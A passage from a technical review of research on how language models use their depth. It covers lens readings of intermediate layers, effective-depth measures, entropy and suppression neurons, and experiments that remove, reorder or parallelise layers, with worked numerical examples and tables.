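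Even with a stable threshold, effective depth would be a position in the stack rather than a number of steps. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) compares trained transformers with a theoretical network that performs a known computation in seven steps. Transformers with more layers than they needed stretched the same computation over all their layers, although performance suffered below a minimum depth. A seven-step computation might cross some threshold at layer 18 in a 28-layer model and at layer 36 in a 56-layer model. The effective depth would double while the number of steps stayed at seven.

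### Readable does not mean finished

A model hasn't necessarily finished by layer 40 just because the logit lens can read the answer there. One reason is that the lens can find the right top word long before the probabilities settle. If *Rome* has a probability of 40% at layer 40 and 90% at the end, it may rank first in both places, but sampling at layer 40 would produce it less than half as often. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the smallest part of a model's computation that reproduces its output. A small part, mostly in the early layers, was enough for the most likely words, but reproducing the rest of the distribution took more.

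The top word can change too, as in the first section's example, where *Paris* ranked first halfway up but the final prediction was *Rome*. Researchers can identify the layer where a prediction became final only after seeing the last layer's output. Averaging over many tokens also hides the cases where the prediction changed late. For example, an average overlap of 0.3 could mean that the lens gets all five words right at 30% of positions and none at the rest.

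The lens can also detect an answer late. The model may have computed the answer at layer 25 but stored it in directions that the output matrix doesn't read, so the lens finds it only at layer 40. The model may therefore have the answer before the readable layer, and may keep working on it afterward.

### Similar states and removable layers

An even smaller number comes from comparing the residual stream at different layers. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, score how similar the states after each pair of layers are, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their measure amounts to one divided by the average score, counting each state's perfect match with itself:

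$$D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{m=1}^{L} s_{lm}}$$

Here $s_{lm}$ is the similarity between the states after layers $l$ and $m$. $D_{\text{eff}}$ equals $L$ if all the states are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, $D_{\text{eff}}$ was between 1.15 and 2.30.

The value can be below 2 even when every layer contributes equally and no two layers do the same thing, because the running sum makes neighbouring states alike. Suppose every layer adds an equally large update unrelated to all the others. The states after layers $l$ and $m$, with $l < m$, then have $l$ updates in common, and their similarity is $l/m$. The formula then gives $2L/(L+1)$, which is below 2 for any number of layers $L$. Networks with random weights gave values similar to those of trained networks. As a share of total layers, the value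 was 0.035 for an untrained copy of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.046 for the trained model.

Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below $2L/(L+1)$, by 20% to 44%, and Gahtan and colleagues attribute most of that gap to correlation between the layers' updates. They warn against reading the number as a count of unused layers, and contrast it with pruning studies that removed 25% to 50% of the layers. Those studies measure how much damage a model can take and still do a given task, so the result depends on the task. Csordás and colleagues cite work in which removing half of a model's layers had little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but a larger effect on maths.

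Some researchers score the layers instead of counting them. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) uses a causal score for a layer's effect on all later layers, a usefulness score based on a linear approximation, and a permutation score for redundancy. Across models trained at different depths, layers in the deeper models had less effect on later layers, were less useful and were more redundant. The three scores show the same trend in this study, but they do not give a common number of effective layers.

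### The same measures in protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* found weak late layers in protein models too, using layer-skipping tests. Its tuned-lens results, from seven families of these models, broadly match those for language models. The lens's top choice often matched the model's final one from early on, while the KL divergence fell most clearly in the later layers. Matching the top choice is easier in protein models because there are only about 20 amino acids to choose from. In the larger ESM2 models, however, this agreement rose most in the final layers.

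The researchers also read predictions from every layer and tested them on ProteinGym, a collection of 217 laboratory datasets on the effects of mutations. This gives a practical measure of effective depth, the layer after which predictions stop improving much. The larger ESM2 models did well by the middle layers, and the larger ProGen2 models improved little after the first half. ProGen3 improved more steadily, and its late layers did not become weaker relative to the early ones as the model grew. ProGen3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and the researchers suggest this may help it use its depth.

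ESM3 reverses the usual order. Its predictions hardly improved over the first 60% of its layers, and most of the gains came later. The model takes a protein's amino-acid sequence and its three-dimensional structure as input. Its internal states for the two were very similar through those early layers, then diverged sharply. The researchers suggest that the early layers mainly convert both inputs into a shared form, and that the later layers do most of the prediction.

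## Do late layers sharpen the output distribution?

In Llama 3.1 70B, the logit lens shows the prediction settling in the second half of the network, as expected if those layers mostly refine it. Csordás and colleagues applied the lens after every layer and compared each resulting prediction with the model's final output. From about the middle of the network, the KL divergence between the two falls, and the overlap between their five most likely tokens rises sharply. Both changes start at roughly the depth where layers stop affecting later tokens and where the cosine similarity turns positive. Csordás and colleagues take this agreement as support for their view that the second half mostly refines the prediction.

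The divergence from the final output has to reach zero after the last layer in any network, so the fall in the curves is not itself evidence of refinement. Only its starting point and steepness are informative. The curves also don't show how the distribution changes. Sharpening means that probability concentrates on fewer words, but a late layer can also bring a distribution closer to its final form by changing the top word or by spreading the probability out.

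### Sharpening, reordering and flattening

Entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one word has all the probability, and with three candidates it is at most $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. Suppose that before the last few layers the lens gives *Rome*, *Paris* and *pizza* scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows three things those layers might do.

| Late update | Final scores | Final probabilities | Final entropy | KL divergence before the update |
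|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.83 | 0 |
| Sharpens | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Reorders | 1, 2, 0 | 24.5%, 66.5%, 9.0% | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Flattens | 1, 0.5, 0 | 50.6%, 30.7%, 18.6% | 1.02 | 0.07 |

The KL divergence drops to zero after each of the three updates, so a falling curve is consistent with all of them. The overlap measure compares sets of words and ignores their order, so it doesn't detect the reordering. Entropy distinguishes sharpening from flattening but doesn't change when two words swap probabilities. Describing what late layers do therefore requires at least the top word and the entropy as well as the divergence.

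### Common words first

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) tracked the top-ranked next word through the layers of four open models with up to 8 billion parameters: GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They cut English Wikipedia passages at random points and used the tuned lens to read the models' predictions after every layer.

After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top token is one of the ten most common tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with about a third in the final output. Roughly 80% of these early predictions change by the last layer. When the first layer's top token is a rare one, outside the thousand most common, it changes almost every time.

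Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that a common word is the best guess when the model has little context, and that the model replaces it as attention brings in more of the text. But they count any replacement of the top word as refinement, a much broader use of the term than Csordás and colleagues make. The model discards four out of five early guesses, so this process builds the prediction even though Gupta and colleagues call it refinement.

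It is also unclear whether the early guesses come from the model or the lens. With the ordinary logit lens, Gupta and colleagues found that rare tokens dominated the early layers, which is nearly the opposite result. They attribute this to the logit lens's known unreliability there. A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of rare tokens, so a lens that returns near-random tokens will mostly return rare ones.

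The logit lens can also distort a curve by detecting an answer late. Suppose layer 40 stores strong evidence for *Rome* in a direction that the output matrix maps to zero, and layer 60 copies it into a direction that raises the logit for *Rome*. With the logit lens, *Rome* suddenly becomes the top prediction at layer 60, whereas the tuned lens can learn the copying step as part of its matrix $A_l$ and rank *Rome* first from layer 40. Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens, so part of the change they found near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B may be this kind of coordinate change.

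The tuned lens has its own bias toward common words. It is trained to match the final distribution, so when a state contains little information, its best reading is close to the model's average output, which common words dominate. Gupta and colleagues first checked the average probability the tuned lens gives common words, and found it about the same at each layer as in the final output. This doesn't settle much, because a lens that ignored the residual stream and always returned the average output would pass the same test. In a better check, they trained a new lens in which the word "the" counted a thousand times less, and "the" was still the second most frequent top word in the early layers. The preference for common words therefore probably reflects something in the early states, but a lens can't show whether later layers use it as a guess.

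### Harder words arrive later

The averages hide large differences between words. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which have 32 layers each, determiners such as "the" first reach the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives do so closer to layer 20. Because common words rank high in early layers by default, Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last layer at which each word entered the top ranks, and found the same order.

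Factual answers take even more layers to reach the top rank. Gupta and colleagues used factual questions from MQuAKE and kept those that the model answered correctly. One-token answers first reached the top rank around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. For longer answers, the first token reached it only around layer 25 in both models. In Pythia-6.9B, the first, second and third tokens of three-token answers did so at about layers 27, 20 and 12. Later tokens are easier to predict because the earlier ones are already in the text, as with "City" after "New York".

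Gupta and colleagues suggest that the first token needs more layers because the model has to anticipate the rest of the answer. A simpler possibility is that names that take several tokens tend to be less common, so the facts may be harder to recall. The comparison also depends on which answers it includes. When the models recalled a wrong fact, multi-token answers did not need more layers than one-token answers, although their second token still needed fewer layers than their first.

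If a word first reaches the top rank at layer 27 of 32, the late layers changed the prediction for that token rather than refining a choice already made. An average over ordinary text can easily miss such cases, because much of it consists of function words, punctuation and the predictable ends of names.

### Is choosing between options refinement?

Multiple-choice questions make it possible to distinguish finding the possible answers from picking one. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples and then a question, either from MMLU, where the answer is A, B, C or D, or from a sentiment test, where it is "positive" or "negative". By about the middle of the network, the tuned lens ranks the valid answers at the top. The remaining layers reorder these answers. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B keeps changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the sentiment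 test, "positive" stays ahead on average until the last layer.

Activation patching supports the split without relying on a lens. Gupta and colleagues copied the state at the answer position of a sentiment question into an MMLU question at the same layer. When they did this in the early layers, the model still answered with a letter. Beyond a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative", although the MMLU question offered neither option. In three of the four models, this switch came at about the layer where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options highest. In Llama 3 8B, the tuned lens estimate was too late because near misses, such as "neutral" or a lower-case letter, held some of the top ranks for some layers.

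This experiment locates where the set of answers becomes fixed, but not where one of them is selected. To find where the choice occurs, one could copy a state from a question whose answer is B into a question whose answer is C, and look for the first layer at which the output becomes B.

When late layers pick the right option letter, they may be composing or refining, and the token ranks look the same in both cases. Only two tokens out of tens of thousands trade places at the output, but choosing the right letter requires knowing the answer and finding the option that matches it. If earlier layers have worked out that the answer is Rome and, separately, that option B says "Rome", a late layer that combines these two results to raise the score of B is doing composition. If an earlier layer has already identified B as correct and the late layers only strengthen that signal, they are refining.

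*Calibration Across Layers* (Joshi, Ahmad and Modi, 2025) applied the logit lens to Phi-2, a 32-layer Microsoft model, on MMLU's humanities questions. Accuracy stays near the 25% expected from guessing until about layer 22, rises until layer 26 and then hardly changes. The model's choice therefore becomes readable about 70–80% of the way through the network, in the half that supposedly only refines the prediction. Some of that rise could again be a change of coordinates, with the answer present earlier in a form that the lens can't read.

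### Four stages

Lad and colleagues propose dividing the layers into four stages rather than two halves. They studied 16 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Phi families, with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their evidence comes from probes, lens readings, individual neurons, and tests in which they deleted or swapped layers.

The early layers do *detokenisation*, which means recombining what the tokeniser split up. A word like "refurbishments" arrives as several tokens, and one attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B combines information from them at the last one. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens. The next layers do *feature engineering*, which means computing what the words mean in context. Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same sense in two sentences, and the probes did best on the middle layers.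 The logit lens still gives a high-entropy prediction there, so the model has information about meaning but has not yet turned it into a confident choice of next word.

*Prediction ensembling* starts around the midpoint. Entropy and divergence from the final output begin to fall steadily, and one kind of neuron becomes more common. A neuron, which is one unit of an MLP sublayer, adds a fixed vector to the stream when it is active. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on every word's score. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) had earlier sorted neurons by this effect in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. Partition neurons split the vocabulary in two, for example by raising the scores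 of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

In five copies of GPT-2 Medium that differed only in their random starting weights, prediction neurons became steadily more common after the halfway point, until suppression neurons suddenly became dominant at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern. Lad and colleagues also found this pattern across their 16 models, with prediction neurons densest at about 85% of the depth. They call the last stretch, where suppression neurons dominate, *residual sharpening*.

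Ensembling means that many neurons contribute to the same prediction. To test for it, Lad and colleagues trained probes on 32 neurons of GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of prediction neurons did better than those on any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top choice. This fits ensemble averaging, but the test is not strong, because a probe with more inputs will usually do better, and the probe was trained for this one task while the model has to predict every kind of word.

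In the main experiment on sharpening, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice and measured the entropy of the final output. Repeating blocks from the second half of the model lowered the entropy below that of the unmodified model, and repeating layers at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. This shows that such layers can sharpen a prediction when run a second time. But the layers that helped most include the peak of the prediction neurons, so the result supports sharpening by the third stage at least as much as by the fourth.

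Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate. Several stages can occur in one layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

### Suppression can flatten too

Having more suppression neurons at the end of the network can sharpen or flatten the prediction, depending on which words they suppress. If *Rome* has a score of 2, *Paris* 1 and a third word 0, *Rome* has a probability of 66.5%. Lowering the other two scores by 1 raises that probability to 84.4%. Lowering *Rome*'s score by 1 instead cuts its probability to 42.2%, tied with *Paris*.

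Gurnee and colleagues found that suppression neurons, which lower the scores of a particular set of tokens, are active far more often when the next token belongs to that set. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years tends to fire when the next token is a year. They infer that such neurons respond when a year is plausible but not certain, and that neurons that raise scores and neurons that lower them combine to produce a better-calibrated estimate. On this reading, the final layers correct the prediction's confidence, which can mean lowering it.

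Another type of neuron changes confidence without favouring any word. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium and called it an *entropy neuron*. It adds an unusually long vector but has almost no direct effect on the scores. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out how such neurons operate (*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, 2024).

The final normalisation explains this. GPT-2 Small has a stream of 768 numbers, and its output matrix maps about a dozen directions in that space to nearly zero. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. That makes the stream longer, so the normalisation divides everything by a larger number and all the scores shrink together. Suppose the stream has length 10 and gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 17.3 in one of those directions makes the total length $\sqrt{100 + 300}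 = 20$. Normalisation then halves the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0, as in the flattening row of the table above, without changing the order of the words.

To check this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activity with its average value and measured the effect on the model's error, once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. For six entropy neurons, it made the effect much smaller, so most of their influence acts through the normalisation. Entropy neurons also appear in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

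An entropy neuron only lowers the model's confidence, but its vector is long and nearly perpendicular to the rest of the stream, so measures based on size and cosine similarity register it as a large contribution of new content. The growth of contributions in the last few layers therefore doesn't by itself show that those layers add new content.

Stolfo and colleagues also found *token frequency neurons*, which push the prediction towards or away from overall word frequencies. When a model is uncertain, its predictions move closer to those frequencies, so the common words that dominate early readings can regain some probability at the end.

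Lower confidence can reduce the training penalty, which is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a model chooses between two words, and the word it ranks first is right 70% of the time. Its average penalty is 0.93 if it always gives that word a probability of 95%, but 0.61 if it gives 70%. Stolfo and colleagues saw this kind of hedging in repeated text, where a model can assign very high probability to a passage continuing as it did before. There, the entropy neurons lowered the model's confidence and so limited the penalty for a confident mistake.

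*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with their post-trained versions. The entropy neurons were largely the same in both, with very similar properties, so they could not explain why the two versions differ in confidence.

### When entropy rises again

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* provides the clearest evidence against the idea that late layers simply sharpen the output distribution. Its prompts are short family stories that end in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the next word should be a family relation. In models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 14 billion parameters, the logit lens gives family words a very high combined probability from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In almost all of these models, that probability then dips in the final layers. Entropy falls once the family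 words become readable through the logit lens and rises again near the end.

The paper suggests that the final layers may be improving calibration, and cites Lv and colleagues, who found a similar "anti-overconfidence" effect in factual recall. That is plausible, but a rise in entropy doesn't establish it. Some of the probability moves away from family words, and the sentence could reasonably continue in other ways, such as "Michael's only daughter", so the final layers may be restoring alternatives that the lens did not show earlier. In one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, the final layers also reduce accuracy. On the longest stories, lens accuracy reaches 50% in the middle layers, but the final output is right only 10% of the time and often starts with a blank line to fill in. The paper attributes this partly to the model's training on prompts with a different format.

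Joshi and colleagues measured calibration directly. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. In Phi-2, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grows from layer 25 to layer 28, then shrinks from layer 28 to layer 31, the last. Accuracy barely changes over most of these layers. The model's readable prediction thus becomes overconfident after the answer is largely settled, and the last few layers reduce that overconfidence. Joshi and colleagues also found that small shifts along one direction in the residual stream improved calibration without reducing accuracy. This suggests that the adjustment involves more than the entropy neurons of the final layer.

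These results seem to conflict with those of Lad and colleagues, who found that entropy generally falls towards the end. The two groups tested many of the same models, so the difference probably comes from the text. Lad and colleagues averaged over a million tokens of varied writing, where most middle-layer predictions are still vague enough for later layers to sharpen. The family stories and multiple-choice questions allow only a few sensible answers. Once the middle layers have put nearly all the probability on those, later layers can hardly sharpen the prediction further and may well need to soften it.

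The choice of lens also affects whether a late rise in entropy is visible. The tuned lens learns to match how spread out the final distribution is, and its added vector $b_l$ can lengthen the stream in directions the output matrix ignores, as an entropy neuron does. It would therefore tend to hide the late rise by including it in the earlier readings. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* uses the logit lens specifically to measure how close each state is to one from which the answer can be read directly. But the model never outputs those intermediate distributions, and ordinary training doesn't penalise them for overconfidence. Disabling the entropy neurons would show how much of the late rise they cause.

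## Can layers be removed, reordered or run side by side?

Csordás and colleagues measured dependence between layers by skipping one layer and observing the effect on the others. Other researchers have made larger changes to trained models by removing whole blocks of layers, changing their order, or giving several layers the same input so that none could use another's output. Removing layers tests whether the model needs what they contribute. Reordering layers or running them in parallel keeps every layer but changes the inputs, which tests whether the layers need one another's outputs.

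### What a parallel run leaves out

Let $f(h)$ and $g(h)$ be the contributions of two neighbouring layers. Run in sequence, they turn the residual stream $h$ into

$$h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))$$

In parallel, both read the same $h$, and the result is

$$h + f(h) + g(h)$$

The two results differ by $g(h+f(h)) - g(h)$, which is approximately $g'(h)f(h)$, where $g'(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives that describes how $g$ responds to small changes in its input. The difference is small if the first layer adds little and the second isn't very sensitive to that addition. It corresponds to the pair term in Dherin and Munn's expansion.

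Suppose two layers each add a tenth of their input to it, so that $f(h) = g(h) = 0.1h$. Running them in sequence gives $1.21h$, and running them side by side gives $1.20h$, an error of $0.01h$. Removing the second layer gives $1.10h$, an error eleven times as large. Swapping the layers changes the result by about $g'(h)f(h) - f'(h)g(h)$, which is zero here because the two layers are identical.

Small errors from running layers in parallel can add up. Twenty such layers in sequence multiply $h$ by $1.1^{20}$, or 6.73. Running them as ten parallel pairs gives $1.2^{10}$, or 6.19, which is 8% less. Running all twenty in parallel gives 3, which is 55% less, because the calculation leaves out the interactions among all 190 pairs and every longer chain. In real models, normalisation removes errors that only change the stream's length. The damage comes from errors that change its direction, and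 these can partly cancel.

A layer's small contribution can still matter if a later layer amplifies it. If the first layer writes a signal of size 0.01 and the second multiplies it by 50, running the two in parallel loses 0.5, because the second layer no longer receives the signal. *CQIL* (2024) reports that the inputs to different layers become more alike with depth, especially in larger models, and calls such layers "quasi-independent". Similar inputs make running layers in parallel more likely to work, but the outputs must be tested to confirm that it does.

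### Iterative estimation

Experiments on image classifiers first suggested that networks might still work with layers removed or reordered. When Veit and colleagues removed any one layer from a conventional 15-layer network, its error on CIFAR-10 rose to about 90%, the rate expected from guessing among ten categories. Removing a block from a residual network raised the error far less, and shuffling its blocks raised it only gradually as more were moved.

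Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed an explanation in which a group of successive blocks works on one set of features. The first block makes a rough estimate of each feature's value, and the rest improve it without changing what the feature stands for. Removing a block then leaves the next one with a poorer estimate of the same features, which it can still use.

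They express this as a condition on averages. If $a_i^k$ is the value of feature $i$ after block $k$, and $A_i$ is the value it is converging to, then

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

An estimate may be too high for one picture and too low for another, but the errors should average zero. Greff and colleagues tested this by running 5,000 pictures through a 50-layer network whose blocks form four groups. In the first three groups, the errors averaged close to zero, and their spread shrank from block to block. The fourth group tended to underestimate.

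This is weak evidence for their explanation. The condition implies that each block's contributions average zero, but that can also be true of a block that writes an entirely new feature. The spread would also tend to shrink in any such network, because fewer blocks remain to change the value. A visualisation they reproduce from another study is more direct evidence. Of the nine image patches that most activated one unit in the first block, three showed light sources and six showed shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed highlights, so the unit had become more selective for much the same feature.

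In iterative estimation, unlike ensemble averaging, each block reads the current estimate before correcting it, so the order of the blocks can matter. Greff and colleagues acknowledge that a network could come to rely on a particular order. Iterative estimation applies to features at any level, whereas the refinement discussed in earlier sections concerns the final prediction. In these image networks, the internal representation changes size where one group of blocks ends. A transformer's residual stream keeps the same width throughout, so its architecture does not mark such boundaries.

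### Removing layers from language models

In language models, the damage from removing a layer depends heavily on which layer it is. Lad and colleagues removed each layer in turn from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. Removing a single middle layer usually did little harm, but removing the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading the probability over a great many words. The researchers regard the first layer as an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors. Without it, the later layers receive input unlike what they saw in training.

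Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers. For every block of a given length, they measured the angle between the residual stream entering it and the stream leaving it, then deleted the block with the smallest angle. That block was usually in the deeper part of the network but did not include the last layer. They then "healed" the model by training it briefly on at most 328 million tokens of ordinary web text.

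Removing layers barely changed accuracy on MMLU up to a point, after which accuracy fell abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. That point was 45–55% of the layers in the Llama 2 family, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen family. The widely repeated finding that half the layers are dispensable therefore describes the Llama 2 family, released in 2023, on knowledge questions.

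Even for those models, whose multiple-choice score stayed flat, the error in next-word prediction after healing still rose steadily with the number of layers removed. A multiple-choice score changes only when a wrong option overtakes the right one, so the right answer's probability can fall without changing the score.

Llama 2 70B got worse on two other tests, GSM8K and HellaSwag, as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. To check whether the drop came from errors accumulating over long written answers, they had the model write out its reasoning for MMLU questions. Its accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range in the number of layers removed. They suggest that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

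### The mathematics exception

Newer models show the same gap between knowledge questions and mathematics. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers the intact models had written. With the better retraining data, Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tests that required written answers.

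Retraining on GSM8K problems helped but did not fully restore accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B recovered from 0.9% to 51.5%, compared with 79.3% before pruning. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral 7B reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1%. Shrestha and colleagues worked with limited computing power and do not claim that full recovery is impossible. They also tested Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers and about 94 billion tokens of further training. It scored 23.9% on GSM8K, although its developers reported stronger results after more training on mathematics and code.

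Shrestha and colleagues removed one layer at a time from models and gave them 200 arithmetic problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, scoring only the first token of each answer. Removing layers near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B caused large drops in accuracy. The test didn't require a long written solution, so the model was failing at the arithmetic itself. In one word problem, a pruned model correctly worked out that it needed 32 × 6, but gave the result as 364 instead of 192.

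*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar error on a shopping problem when middle layers of Llama 2 7B were run in parallel. As in the earlier example, the model set up the problem correctly but got a calculation wrong, giving 16.50 × 3 as 50.50 instead of 49.50.

Arithmetic may be fragile because it needs several layers in the right order, or because it tolerates so little error. A slight distortion of the model's internal state can easily turn a 4 into a 5 but still leave a summary acceptable. Code also requires precision, and removing layer 23 of Qwen 2.5 7B made the model write mismatched brackets. Summarisation generally held up well in the single-layer tests. These results show that the removed layers matter for mathematics, but not that reasoning takes place in the late layers. The most sensitive layers for arithmetic were near the middle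 in Llama and deeper in Qwen.

### Shuffling layers and repeating one

Lad and colleagues also swapped neighbouring layers and found that this did less harm than removing one of them. Sun and colleagues tested longer stretches of layers in Llama 2 7B. They kept the first and last layers in place and changed the middle ones in six ways, without retraining. They scored each version on five tests of word prediction, common sense, science and mathematics, and took the median. The changes ranked as follows, from least to most harmful.

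| Change to the middle layers | How it works |
|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All read the same input, and their averaged output goes through them again, three times in all |
| Random order | All run once, in a shuffled sequence |
| Reverse order | All run once, from last to first |
| Parallel | All read the same input once, and the model averages their outputs |
| Skipping | None run |
| Repeating the centre layer | One layer runs in place of all the others |

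The model scored higher with the layers in reverse order than with the layers skipped. The layers can evidently use input from layers that normally come after them, which suggests that they share a way of representing information. But they are not copies of one another, because scores soon fell to the level of guessing when the centre layer replaced them all.

Part of that damage probably comes from overshooting. Ten perpendicular vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length 3.2, while ten identical ones add up to length 10. Repeating a layer may therefore push the stream much further in one direction than it moved during training. Sun and colleagues found signs of this in the internal states, which drifted apart as the centre layer repeated. When they skipped the same layers, the usual pattern of similarity between states remained.

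The result counts against the smooth-path account, in which neighbouring layers could replace one another. It is compatible with ensemble averaging, because a repeated layer is likely to make similar errors each time, and similar errors don't cancel.

The success of looping also has a simple possible explanation. Averaging the outputs of $M$ layers gives

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(h)$$

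so the total update is only $1/M$ of the sum in the ordinary parallel approximation. Running the group $k$ times brings it back to roughly $k/M$ of that sum. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of loops grew roughly in proportion to $M$, as it would if looping mainly restored the lost size. They suggest instead that some layers contribute only once others have prepared the right input. Adding the contributions, rather than averaging them, would help to separate the two explanations.

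Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to reordering. Pythia already runs the attention and MLP of each layer side by side, so it may have fewer sequential steps to spare. Most of the changes reduced performance more on mathematics and science questions than on common-sense questions.

### Running layers side by side

Running layers in parallel is useful in practice because separate processors can work on different layers at the same time. *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs* (Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues, 2025) uses perplexity to measure how much this worsens the model's predictions. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average penalty $-\ln p$. A perplexity of 6.2 means the predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 6.2 equally likely tokens.

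Shuffling ten layers in the middle of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, raised its perplexity to 9.1, and running ten in parallel raised it to 9.3. Running neighbouring layers in parallel pairs worked over a much longer stretch. With layers 4 to 29 paired, the model had only 19 sequential steps left, and its perplexity was again 9.1. That rise is not trivial, since the typical probability of the correct token fell from about 16% in the unmodified model to 11%.

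In *FFN Fusion* (FFN is another name for the MLP sublayer), Bercovich, Dabbah and colleagues (2025) tested larger models. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which an automated search had removed many attention sublayers, leaving long runs of MLPs. They could fuse each group of MLPs into a single sublayer by giving them all the same input, because the sum of their outputs is then exactly what one wider MLP would produce.

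The table shows MMLU accuracy in both studies before any retraining.

| Model | Parts run in parallel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Pairs in layers 14–28 | 45.8% | 45.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Pairs in layers 10–28 | 45.8% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pairs in layers 15–25 | 56.1% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Pairs in layers 9–25 | 56.1% | 31.1% |
| 49B version of Llama 3.1 70B | 26 MLPs in two groups | 80.7% | 80.0% |
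| 49B version of Llama 3.1 70B | Two groups of four whole layers | 80.7% | 80.0% |
| 49B version of Llama 3.1 70B | Four groups of four whole layers | 80.7% | 56.1% |
| 253B version of Llama 3.1 405B | 49 MLPs in four groups | 84.2% | 82.8% |

The 253-billion-parameter model is the best evidence that some late computation doesn't need to be sequential. The 49 fused MLPs all come from the second half of the original 126-layer network. After about 65 billion tokens of retraining, the model's MMLU accuracy rose to 85.2%, higher than before the fusion. After further training to follow instructions, it scored 86.6% on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, compared with 86.0% for the original 405-billion-parameter model. But the search had already removed the attention sublayers that the model needed least, so there was no attention between the fused MLPs to carry one MLP's result to another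 token.

Fusing MLPs also did less harm than removing them. In the 49-billion-parameter model, fusing 26 MLPs into three lowered a combined score by about 3.5%, while removing 15 lowered it by 5%. Reversing the order of the MLPs gave almost the same scores as fusing them. But including the last MLP of each run in the fused groups lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of chat answers marked out of ten, from 8.25 to 7.30. Fusing the last MLP mainly removes its access to the other MLPs' outputs, so the drop suggests that it uses them.

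Whole layers were harder to run in parallel. Bercovich and colleagues began with the groups of four layers that depended least on one another. Running the first two groups in parallel lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a point in total. Adding the third lowered it by about two more points, and adding the fourth lowered it by another 22. The last two groups were also the earliest in the network, at layers 32–35 and 26–29, so the large drop could reflect stronger dependence among those layers, an accumulation of errors, or both.

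### Reordering and levels of abstraction

Weak dependence alone does not show that layers work at the same level of abstraction, although Calvo González and colleagues interpret their shuffling results as a sign that many do. Suppose layer 20 identifies a word as a verb, and layer 21 detects sarcasm from features that layers 5 to 15 wrote. Sarcasm is the more abstract property, but swapping the two layers changes nothing because neither uses the other's result. Two layers can also work on the same feature and still need a fixed order, if the second corrects an error that the first tends to leave.

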